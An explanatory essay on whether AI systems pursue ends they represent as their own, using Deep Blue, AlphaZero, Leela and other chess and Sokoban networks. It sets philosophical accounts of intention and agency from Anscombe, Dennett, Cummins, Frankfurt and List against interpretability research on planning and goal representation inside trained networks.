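# Intentionality and understanding in AI systems: can a system pursue ends it does not represent as its own?

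## The question and the notions it depends on

A chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, has the goal of winning because people built it that way. Philosophers of mind and action disagree about whether such a program pursues an end at all, whether the end belongs to the program or only to its builders, and whether anything it does counts as intentional if it does not understand what it is doing. The same questions arise for language models and other AI systems, which get their goals from training and instructions. They also arise for people, who take orders, hide their motives from themselves and sometimes do things without knowing it. Most of the useful distinctions come from thinking about people first.

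One move is enough to set the questions out. On 11 May 1997, in New York, the IBM computer Deep Blue played the last game of its match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, with the score level. On its eighth move it captured a pawn with a knight, on a square where Black could take the knight in return. Kasparov resigned eleven moves later, and Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match of several games. Here are four things someone might say about that eighth move:

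- Deep Blue moved the knight.
- Deep Blue moved the knight in order to win.
- Deep Blue intended to win.
- Deep Blue knew that it was trying to win.

Hardly anyone disputes the first, although a member of IBM's team physically moved the piece. Chess commentators often say things like the second. The third makes many people hesitate, and few would accept the fourth. Yet all four describe the same event. In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) observed that a single action has many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under some and not others. A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing but not that he is waking the neighbours. On Donald Davidson's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". If Deep Blue's move was not intentional under any description, then on Davidson's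 account the machine did not act.

### Intentionality and intention

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about the weather has it, and so does a fear of dogs. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the closest thing to a synonym. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the picture behind it is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets.

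Intention is a much narrower notion than intentionality. An intention is the state of being set on doing something, or the purpose with which someone does it. Intentions have intentionality, since an intention to visit the zoo is about visiting the zoo. But beliefs, hopes and hatreds have it too, and none of those is a plan to do anything. John Searle, who wrote one of the standard books on intentionality, treated the similarity of the two words as a pun. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, agrees with Searle that intentions have no special place in the theory of intentionality.

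The adjective "intentional" goes with both "intentionality" and "intention", so it is easy to confuse having states that are about something with doing something on purpose. Deep Blue's memory held states that stood for the pieces and squares, so the machine may well have had intentionality, but it does not follow that it took a pawn intentionally. Someone who dreams of a fire also has a state that is about something, without thereby doing anything on purpose. People make the mistake in reverse as well. There may be excellent reasons for thinking that Deep Blue never meant to do anything, but they are not reasons to deny that some of its states were about the chessboard. A machine with no states about anything, however, could not have intentions, because an intention has to be an intention to do something in particular.

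Psychologists have added to the confusion by using "intentionality" to mean doing something on purpose. Malle and Nelson (2003) use it that way throughout *Judging Mens Rea*, an article on the mental element in crime. They draw on experiments that Malle ran with Joshua Knobe in the 1990s. In one, 159 undergraduates wrote down what it means to do something intentionally. Of their definitions, 51 percent mentioned intention, 39 percent belief, 27 percent desire and 23 percent awareness of what one is doing. Students also agreed closely about which of 20 behaviours were intentional, whether or not the experimenters supplied a definition. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, found the same in two replications, the larger with 817 participants.

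When a psychologist reports that intentionality involves awareness, the claim is about what people mean by "on purpose". A philosopher who takes "intentionality" to mean aboutness will hear a contentious thesis, that nothing can represent anything unless it is aware of what it is doing. The two could argue about whether Deep Blue has intentionality without actually disagreeing, because they mean different things by the word.

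Someone can also intend to do something, and succeed, without having done it intentionally. Malle and Knobe told 141 students about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very hard throw, on his first try and then misses badly. While 77 percent agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, only 16 percent said that he hit it intentionally. When the story had him hit it twice in a row, 55 percent said that he had hit it intentionally the first time. Malle and Knobe concluded that skill is part of the ordinary notion of acting intentionally, so wanting and trying are not enough if success is a fluke. Deep Blue, by contrast, had plenty of skill, but it is doubtful whether it was trying to do anything.

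Blame complicates these judgments. Zaibert discusses a puzzle that the journal *Analysis* once set its readers. Brown throws a die hoping for a six and gets one. He also puts one cartridge in a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber, fires at Smith hoping to kill him, and does. The odds are the same, yet we say that Brown killed Smith intentionally and not that he threw the six intentionally. Zaibert's answer is that we use "intentionally" to describe in the case of the die and to condemn in the case of the shooting. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, make a related distinction. People seem to judge what somebody intends by the person's psychology, but whether they call the behaviour intentional depends partly on whether it was morally good or bad. This is a reason to begin with a chess move, since no one blames a computer for sacrificing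 a knight. It is also a reason to be cautious about applying judgments about chess to machines that hurt people.

The second description of Deep Blue's move, which uses the phrase "in order to win", may already credit Deep Blue with an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three guises of intention: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. "In order to" can report the second of these, but it also fits hearts, which beat in order to move blood and intend nothing. An end, or goal, is a state of affairs at which behaviour aims. The word "end" is useful because saying that a system has one does not imply that it intends anything.

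### Four ways in which an end can be one's own

To say that Deep Blue represented winning as its own end could mean any of four things, and they are not equally demanding.

1. Something in the system represents the end. Some internal state stands for winning, and the system uses it as standing for winning. The alternative is a system whose behaviour reliably leads to wins although nothing inside it stands for a win.
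2. The system represents the end as the end of this very system. A state that stands for "White wins" is not yet one that stands for "I win", even in a machine that happens to be playing White. A spectator with money on White has the first thought without the second.
3. The system knows that it has the end. People can be wrong about this, or simply ignorant, even where the end shapes a great deal of what they do.
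4. The system endorses the end, in the sense that it stands behind the end and would not give it up if it could. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes up the example of Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. On List's reading Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, and he was not prepared to do that.

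The first three build on one another. Knowing that an end is one's own requires representing it as one's own, which in turn requires representing it. But someone can endorse an end without representing it as their own. A woman might approve of thrift and live thriftily without ever thinking of thrift as something she aims at.

Human cases show how the answers vary. The last column of the table answers a fifth question, where the end came from.

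| Case, with the end in italics | Represents it? | As one's own? | Knows of having it? | Endorses it? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn turns toward a touch on the cheek and so finds the breast (*getting milk*) | Probably not | No | No | No | Evolution |
| A man pumps water into a house for wages, knowing that his employer has poisoned it (*the death of the household*) | Yes | No, as the employer's | Does not have it | No | The employer |
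| A man does charity work to outshine his brother, and sincerely denies it (*outshining the brother*) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Family history |
| A conscript follows orders in a war he thinks unjust (*holding a bridge*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Orders |
| A volunteer under the same orders believes in the war (*holding a bridge*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Orders |
| A smoker who wishes she could quit goes out at midnight (*getting cigarettes*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Her own craving |
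| Luther refuses to recant (*upholding his criticism*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | His own convictions |

Some of these entries are open to argument. The man at the pump is adapted from an example of Anscombe's. She imagined him saying that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job of pumping. By her test, that answer does not make the poisoning intentional, though she went on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are by saying so. The *Intention* entry disagrees about a similar case and counts the man as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. Both views allow that the deaths are not his end. He knows what the pumping will achieve, and he represents that result in full, as somebody else's end.

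The jealous brother is a harder case. He drops the soup kitchen when his brother moves away, and takes up whatever their father last praised. This flexibility is difficult to explain without supposing that something in him keeps track of how he, in particular, is doing against his brother. That counts against the view that nothing in him represents outshining anybody and that his behaviour merely falls into that pattern. The supposition is still an inference from behaviour, and even a sincere denial from him does not refute it.

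### Where an end came from

A conferred end is one that a system has because somebody else designed, trained or instructed it to have it. Winning was a conferred end for Deep Blue. By most accounts, IBM's team had supplied even the knight sacrifice, as part of the machine's opening book, a stored collection of prepared moves. Today's engines get what they have from people less directly. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, trained the neural network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions. They had scored those positions with a network from another engine, Leela, so some of what people gave Stockfish came through a second machine.

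An end that somebody else gave you can still be yours, so the fact that IBM gave Deep Blue the end of winning does not by itself show that the end is IBM's and not Deep Blue's. Both soldiers at the bridge got their end from a superior officer. Both know they have it and will plan and improvise to achieve it, and one of them believes in it wholeheartedly. The smoker illustrates the converse, since nobody gave her the end she pursues and she would be glad to be rid of it.

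A defender of the argument can reply that the soldiers had minds and purposes of their own before the order came and could have refused it, while Deep Blue had nothing with which to accept or refuse. That may be true and may matter a great deal, but the argument now rests on Deep Blue's lack of some form of self-representation or endorsement, rather than on where its end came from. A critic has to show that lack separately. An engine that had acquired the aim of winning by accident, with no designer, would lack self-representation or endorsement just as much.

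People conflate origin, self-representation and understanding because the three mostly occur together in ordinary adults. Someone who decides to learn the cello has usually chosen the goal herself, thinks of it as something she is going to do, and knows roughly what playing the cello involves. Familiar tools lack all three. A hammer, for example, has a purpose only because we have one for it. The English word "own" adds to the confusion, since "her own goal" can mean that she has it, that she thought of it, or that she endorses it. Understanding can occur separately as easily as the other two can. A six-year-old can sincerely announce that she is going to be a notary like her mother and have no idea what a notary does. A chess commentator understands what a win for White would be but is not trying to bring one about.

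The main positions differ over how much of this an agent needs. List requires comparatively little. On this view, an intentional agent acts toward goals based on states that play the roles of belief and desire. If we cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, which Daniel Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance" toward it, that is evidence that it is one. Philosophers who follow Anscombe require more, since they tie intentional action to the agent's own knowledge of what it is doing. Others hold that the ends of a machine like Deep Blue belong to the people who make and use it, and that talk of what the machine wants is shorthand.

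## Where the goal of winning is found in a game-playing engine

Of the four things it could mean for Deep Blue to represent winning as its own end, the least demanding is that something in the machine represents winning at all. Whether a chess engine does this is partly an engineering question, because anyone with the code can look. A good way to locate the goal is to ask what a programmer would have to change to make the engine play to lose. If changing one line would be enough, the goal is more or less in that line, but if the programmer would have to rebuild the whole engine, it is much less clear that the goal is anywhere in particular.

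### Search with an evaluation function

For decades the strongest chess programs, Deep Blue among them, combined a search through possible sequences of moves with an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how this worked in the Stockfish of 2016. Its developers described a position by a list of features, such as material, pawn structure, king safety and how freely the pieces can move. Each feature φ had a weight w, and the evaluation v was the weighted sum:

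v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

If a pawn counts 1 and a knight 3, for example, being a knight up and two pawns down adds 3 − 2 = 1 to White's score. No term in the sum stands for winning. The features are included because positions that score well on them tend to lead to wins.

The search uses these numbers. Suppose White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and White then has two moves after each reply. The program scores the eight resulting positions. Positive scores are good for White, and checkmate by White gets a score higher than any ordinary evaluation could reach, which is 1,000 in this example.

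| White's move | Black's reply | Scores of White's two next moves | Best for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1,000 (checkmate), +2 | +1,000 |
| A | A2 | −3, −1 | −1 |
| B | B1 | 0, +1 | +1 |
| B | B2 | +0.5, +2 | +2 |

The program works backward from the end, using a procedure programmers call minimax. At White's turns it takes the highest number and at Black's turns the lowest, because it assumes Black will do whatever is worst for White. Black would answer A with A2, so A is worth −1. Black would answer B with B1, so B is worth +1, and the program plays B.

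The only checkmate in the tree lies behind A, and the program rightly ignores it because Black can avoid it. The program may never reach that checkmate at all, since real engines use alpha-beta pruning, which skips any branch that cannot change the result. If the program has already calculated that B is worth +1 and then finds that A2 leaves White with −1, A cannot be the better move, so the program does not need to examine A1. In that case, it chooses its move without any internal state that stands for a checkmate.

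To make this engine play to lose, a programmer need only change "highest" to "lowest" at White's turns. A then scores −3 and B scores 0, so the program plays A. The evaluation function and the 1,000 points for checkmate stay the same. Winning is the original engine's goal because of the instruction to take the highest score. The 1,000 points represent a win by White, but they do not make winning the goal by themselves, because a program that writes match reports could use the same number to represent a win.

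Engines can play some moves without comparing scores. Silver and colleagues mention that engines of this type start the game from an opening book and finish it from a tablebase, a precalculated list of the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. If the usual account of Deep Blue's knight sacrifice is right, the machine looked the move up in its opening book. In that case, saying that it took the pawn in order to win describes the people who compiled the book, or the way the machine as a whole was set up, rather than anything that happened inside it on move eight.

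*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as still relying on alpha-beta search, even with its neural network.

### AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaZero without a handmade evaluation function. They gave it the rules of chess and had it play 44 million games against itself, starting from random play. After four hours of training it was outplaying Stockfish.

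The engine is built around a neural network that takes in a position, with the board turned to the side of the player to move, and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability to each possible move. The value, v, is a forecast of the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because v is an average, it does not quite represent winning. For example, a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both have a value of 0.

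During training, DeepMind's algorithm adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the forecast was. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term compares the policy with π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. If one move received 70 percent of the visits and another received 30 percent, the term is smallest when the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The last term keeps the parameters small.

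This formula rewards the network for forecasting the result accurately and for matching its policy to the search, but not for winning. A network that forecasts −1 and then loses has made no forecasting error. Any pressure toward winning therefore has to come from the search.

AlphaZero's search is called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs hundreds of simulated continuations from the current position, 800 per move during training. At each step a simulation follows a move that has a high value so far, a high probability from the policy, and few earlier visits. In the form that AlphaZero took over from AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor for the game of Go, the rule is to pick the move with the largest

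Q + k · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through the move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times simulations have tried it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and k is a constant. With k = 1 and N = 100, three moves might stand like this:

| Move | Q | P | n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 79 | 0.375 |
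| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.433 |

The next simulation tries C, which has had few visits. If the search stopped now, however, AlphaZero would play A, because in matches it plays the move with the most visits. In the long run, the search visits moves with high values more often, so the program favours moves that it rates as likely to lead to wins.

DeepMind could have trained AlphaZero to lose by swapping the +1 and −1 scores for finished games and changing nothing else. The rest of the algorithm does not depend on what counts as winning. DeepMind used it, with different game rules, to train separate programs for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. Making the swap after training, however, would have little effect until late in a game, when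 simulations begin to reach checkmates. Until then, the search would depend on a network that had learned its forecasts and move preferences under the old scoring, a very short rule that had affected millions of parameters by the end of training.

### Strong play without search

Another group at Google DeepMind removed the search altogether. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, they had Stockfish 16 estimate the player's chance of winning. Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns, and they converted these with a standard formula:

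win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A lead of one pawn gives about a 59 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three pawns about 75 percent. Researchers then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to reproduce the 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299.

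In the main version, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted win percentage. It still maximises a score, but only over the moves currently available, without working through the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version by behavioural cloning, or copying an expert's choices. That network outputs a probability for each move, and the program plays the most probable one. None of these probabilities represents how well the game is going. In a comparison of small networks, the cloning version solved 65.7 percent of puzzles and the version that predicts win percentages solved 83.3 percent, though much of the gap seems to have arisen because the cloning version had far fewer training examples.

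The results of the games played no part in training either version. AlphaZero's z came from games that AlphaZero had won or lost, whereas these networks learned from another engine's output. Making the main version play to lose is still easy, because the program could choose the move with the lowest percentage. This would not work with the cloning version. Its least probable moves are the ones that Stockfish is least likely to choose, and its training did little to teach it which of those are worst. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its ranking of the legal moves agreed with Stockfish's at only 0.116, compared with 0.259 for the main version. Making the cloning version play to lose would require retraining it on examples from a player that was trying to lose.

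The main version was trained on scores that don't distinguish quick checkmates from slow ones. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an ordinary score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all of these cases as 100 percent. In one game against a human, a small version of the network could have forced mate in three with a knight move but played a different knight move that took five. The program also keeps no record of its plans, so it may start on another winning line at the next turn. Sometimes it keeps switching until it draws or even loses a completely won game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the problem by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

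The drifting follows directly from the way the researchers labelled the training data, so we don't need to explain it by saying that the program pursues winning but is bad at finishing. We could predict this behaviour from the description "it picks moves with a high win percentage", but not from "it is trying to win". The program looks as if it is trying to win because, in most positions, both descriptions would lead us to expect the same moves.

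### Dennett's queen and Cummins's inexplicit information

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett regarded the description as perfectly proper, even though nothing in the rival program amounted to that thought.

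Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agreed that such descriptions are common and useful, but asked where the information is if nothing represents it. He first set aside programs that construct the goal while running. For example, a program with a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances could construct the goal of bringing out the queen, even if its code never mentioned early queen moves. That goal would be explicit, because explicitness depends on the representations that exist in the system as it runs. Cummins was interested in programs that never construct such a goal, and he described three ways they could still contain the information.

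Control-implicit information lies in the order in which a program does things. Cummins imagines a program for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. The fact that it is checking the capacitors therefore carries the information that the power supply is fine, although the program has not recorded this anywhere. A chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move is good enough. If its standard for a good move demands a lot of aggression, few early moves will meet it, and the program will keep turning to the queen too soon. In the tree search above, the fact that the program has dropped A also carries the information that A cannot beat B.

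Domain-implicit information depends on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy" get you to Cummins's house without stating its location, but they only work in the right town. A chess program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents answer by forcing it to bring out its queen to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins says, early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal. Much of what makes the cloning network win is also domain-implicit. Its moves lead to checkmate because of the rules of chess and the way people play. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, the network would keep making the same moves.

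Cummins's third case is a rule that the system executes but does not represent. Suppose the program contains the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. The program follows the instruction, and its author believed that the queen should come out early. But Cummins argues that for the program itself, the rule is a disposition to behave in a certain way, like a rubber band's disposition to stretch when someone pulls it. The code stored on the disk does not show that the program represents the rule, he argues, because that code is data for a different system, the interpreter that runs the chess program. If engineers built the chess program directly into the hardware, there would be no stored code, and the program would play the same chess.

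He contrasts this with what such a program does represent, which is the positions of the pieces and the stage of the game. To count as knowledge or belief, a state must exist in the system as it runs, be available as a premise in reasoning and be open to correction by evidence. The program's record of the position can meet these conditions, but its instructions do not.

Cummins was writing about beliefs, but his distinctions also apply to ends. A minimax engine explicitly represents that a certain line ends in checkmate. It does not represent that checkmate is the goal, because "take the highest score" is an instruction it executes. By this standard, the engine explicitly represents winning, but its goal of winning is inexplicit.

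People are in a similar position, so this does not settle the matter against engines. Cummins remarks in a note that putting a rule into memory does not get it executed, since something must also pass control to it. A woman who thinks "I want to win" still needs something to turn that thought into moves. If that were another thought, she would need something to act on it as well, so at some point she must simply act on what she wants. It is therefore not a special defect in an engine that its last step is an instruction it merely executes, though the engine may lack the earlier thought that represents winning as wanted.

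### Plans inside trained networks

Cummins knew what his program contained because he had made it up. Nobody writes the rules inside a trained network, so researchers have to find them by experiment. The best-studied case in chess is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations, or internal values, for each of the 64 squares.

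In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and studied the policy network alone to find out whether it works out future moves internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. They collected 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers mate on h4. They ran the network on a slightly altered version of each puzzle and copied the activations for a single square into its run on the original. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activations for that square must have held information the network needed.

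The square where White's second move would land, such as h4 in the example, was one of the important squares, even though the network had to choose only the first move. Replacing its activations at a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares without a special role in the puzzle, the largest effect averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of White's second move back to that of the first. Removing this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, which identified the landing square of White's second move 92 percent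 of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

The study covered difficult puzzles and a single line of play in each. Cruz (2025) extended it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found faint traces of moves as far ahead as White's fourth, and signs that the network compares alternative lines. The component that carries information backward mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate. Cruz could not say whether these findings showed true planning or very sophisticated pattern matching.

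The puzzle game Sokoban provides stronger evidence on that point. The player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator for trying out moves. They counted the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses actions under the influence of those plans.

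Bush and colleagues' probes could predict from each square's activations whether a box would leave that square and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network more time to compute. Sometimes the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. To change the plans directly, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one and altered the activations to encode the long one. When they altered the agent's own route, the agent took the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent after random changes of similar size. When they altered a box's route, the figures were 56 to 81 percent, compared with 4 to 32 percent.

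In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to work out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, each a grid of values laid over the board, hold the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. The network builds its plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the pieces join up, and it abandons parts of the plan that run into a wall. This is recognisably a planning method that nobody programmed, which makes it hard to say that the network merely behaves as if it planned.

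### Representing a win and playing for one

A network might represent the moves in a plan without representing the goal they serve. In Sokoban, there is at least a candidate for a representation of the goal. Eight of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled mostly mark where the targets are. The network starts building routes at the targets, and its target channels help to stop a route from running past them. So it treats a target as the place where a box should end up, which is close to using an internal state to represent a goal.

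A target square is a feature of the board, like a wall. The designers gave the network the goal of getting every box onto a target, and none of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could label represents that goal, though 21 remained unlabelled. The plan also doesn't seem to depend on having a player to carry it out, since Bush and colleagues found that their network still planned routes for the boxes in levels from which they had removed the player's figure. A more telling experiment would move the network's representation of a target while leaving the board unchanged. If the routes then led to the false target, it would be fair to say that the network represents where the boxes are to go and plans accordingly.

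Leela comes closer to representing a win as such. Its network's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a newer Leela network into simpler components. One is active mainly when the network predicts a very good result, another when it predicts a very bad one, and a third on squares where the player's queen or rook could give check or mate. However, such states can be forecasts rather than aims, like a commentator's view of who is winning.

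An aim would have to influence what the network does, and in one position from the same study, that influence was weak. White could give checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. When Lin and colleagues removed one of White's own pawns, which seemed to have nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 percent. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

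Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the policy chose the winning move at an intermediate layer but switched to another, usually quieter, move by the final layer. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. Jenner's methods gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still representing the winning line. Leela's value output also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen one in 97.0 percent of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

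Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had taught the network to play safe in such positions. They ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, and on average it put 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move. The network would therefore have learned to play that move if the positions had come up in training. The researchers conclude that caution is a habit that helps the network in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it does harm.

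If a person saw a forced mate, judged it best and then played a quiet defensive move, we would look for a competing motive, such as a fear of having miscalculated. If Leela's network did the same, there might be no conflict of motives to explain, because its policy and value are separate outputs and no step inside the network compares them. The network can therefore represent a win as likely while its policy selects a move that gives up the win.

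The engine compares moves during its search. When Sandmann and colleagues switched the search back on and gave it enough time, the engine played the winning moves that its network had rejected, because the search visits moves more often when their predicted results are better. Leela's programmers wrote this rule, and in Cummins's terms the engine executes it without representing it.

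## When goal-directed behaviour counts as pursuing an end

Whether the chess engine Leela pursues an end when its search steers games toward wins depends on how much pursuing an end requires, and accounts of this differ widely. Two simpler machines are useful comparisons. One is a thermostat that switches a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The other is a lookup table that plays perfect noughts and crosses without calculating anything during a game. For each of the 4,520 positions in which the game is unfinished, it lists a move that doesn't give away a win or a draw.

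### Feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, gives the least demanding account. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, and teleological if negative feedback also controls it, meaning that the gap between the present state and the goal drives a correction that shrinks the gap. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is teleological in this sense. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before the snake could correct it.

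The thermostat is the textbook case of negative feedback. A chess engine also qualifies, since it recalculates after every reply. The lookup table is harder to classify because it never measures how far it is from winning, yet it blocks every threat, which looks just like correction from the outside. Rosenblueth and his colleagues wanted to show that we can describe behaviour as purposeful without implying that the future causes the present, and feedback does show that. But as a test for having an end, it admits many systems. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and the only obvious reason to exclude it is that nothing in the marble detects the error.

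### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. We can predict them from its physics, by following the voltages, or from its design, by following the code. We can also take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine wants to win and knows the position, working out what it ought to do, and expecting it to do that. Only the last method is practical for someone playing against the computer. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, a thing with beliefs and desires.

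We could say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is too cold, but a description of its switch is just as short and predicts just as much. Dennett still counted it as the simplest case on a continuum. The intentional stance is more useful with the lookup table, for the same reason it is useful with an engine: "It takes any win you leave it and never loses" predicts much of what the table's 4,520 entries specify. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that held intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

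List keeps Dennett's test, which is whether intentional explanations of a system succeed, but treats success as evidence that the system really is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence indicates that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself. Successful intentional explanations support the existence of agency much as successful explanations that assume gravity support the existence of gravity. The evidence is strongest where we can't do without such explanations.

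We can explain the table's behaviour without the intentional stance, because its entries specify every move. They leave unexplained only why the moves are so good, and the explanation for that lies with whoever compiled them. We would lose more by giving up the stance for a chess engine. The stance lets us explain that the engine declined a pawn because taking it would have lost the queen four moves later. A complete trace of the program contains that fact, but somebody would need an idea of the engine's goal to pick it out from millions of other evaluations.

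### Guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked what is going on while an agent acts. When a spider walks across a table, it moves its own legs. If a boy pulls strings tied to the legs, they may move in the same way, but the spider isn't walking. Frankfurt thought the difference was guidance. On his account, behaviour is purposive if its course can be adjusted to compensate for interference, and it is action if the agent does the guiding. A driver coasting downhill may be guiding the car without touching the controls, because he would brake if he had to.

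Guidance by a mechanism inside an agent is not enough for the agent to be pursuing an end. A person's pupils widen in the dark, and this serves a purpose, but the person doesn't widen them. Frankfurt's contrast between an agent and its mechanisms is difficult to apply to a thermostat or the lookup table, because each has only one mechanism and no larger agent around it. A chess engine has more structure. One routine prunes lines and another allots time, but the choice of move depends on the results of the whole search. This gives at least some meaning to the claim that the engine, rather than one of its routines, guides its play.

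Deep Blue's knight sacrifice would probably still fail the test. If the machine took the move from its opening book and would have played it however badly it rated the position, nothing in it was ready to intervene, as the coasting driver is ready to brake. On the moves it did calculate, Deep Blue guided the hand of the IBM employee at the board, somewhat as the boy guides the spider, except that the employee had agreed to it.

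### Degrees of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on five dimensions rather than looking for a single threshold. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, by which Dung means the ability to act for reasons. A system is minimally goal-directed, in a sense close to Dennett's, if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains that state when disturbed. Bacteria and chess engines qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state.

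A higher degree requires what psychologists call goal-directed control, as opposed to habit. The system must represent how valuable outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and choose by combining the two. A minimax engine does this literally. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish's choices is closer to habit, since it has no separate record of what its moves achieve.

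Chess engines score unevenly on the other dimensions. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without help, and Deep Blue needed a person to move the pieces. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise or endorse them is sufficient for intentionality, but no chess engine can reflect in this way. Planning counts only if the system has learned what leads to what. On a strict reading, AlphaZero gets credit for planning but Deep Blue does not. That seems harsh, because although IBM's team built in the search method, Deep Blue computed during the game that a particular check would force a particular reply.

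| Account | Thermostat | Lookup table | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Dennett | Yes, as the simplest case | Yes, within a tiny domain | Yes |
| List | Little evidence of agency | Little, since the entries suffice | Good evidence |
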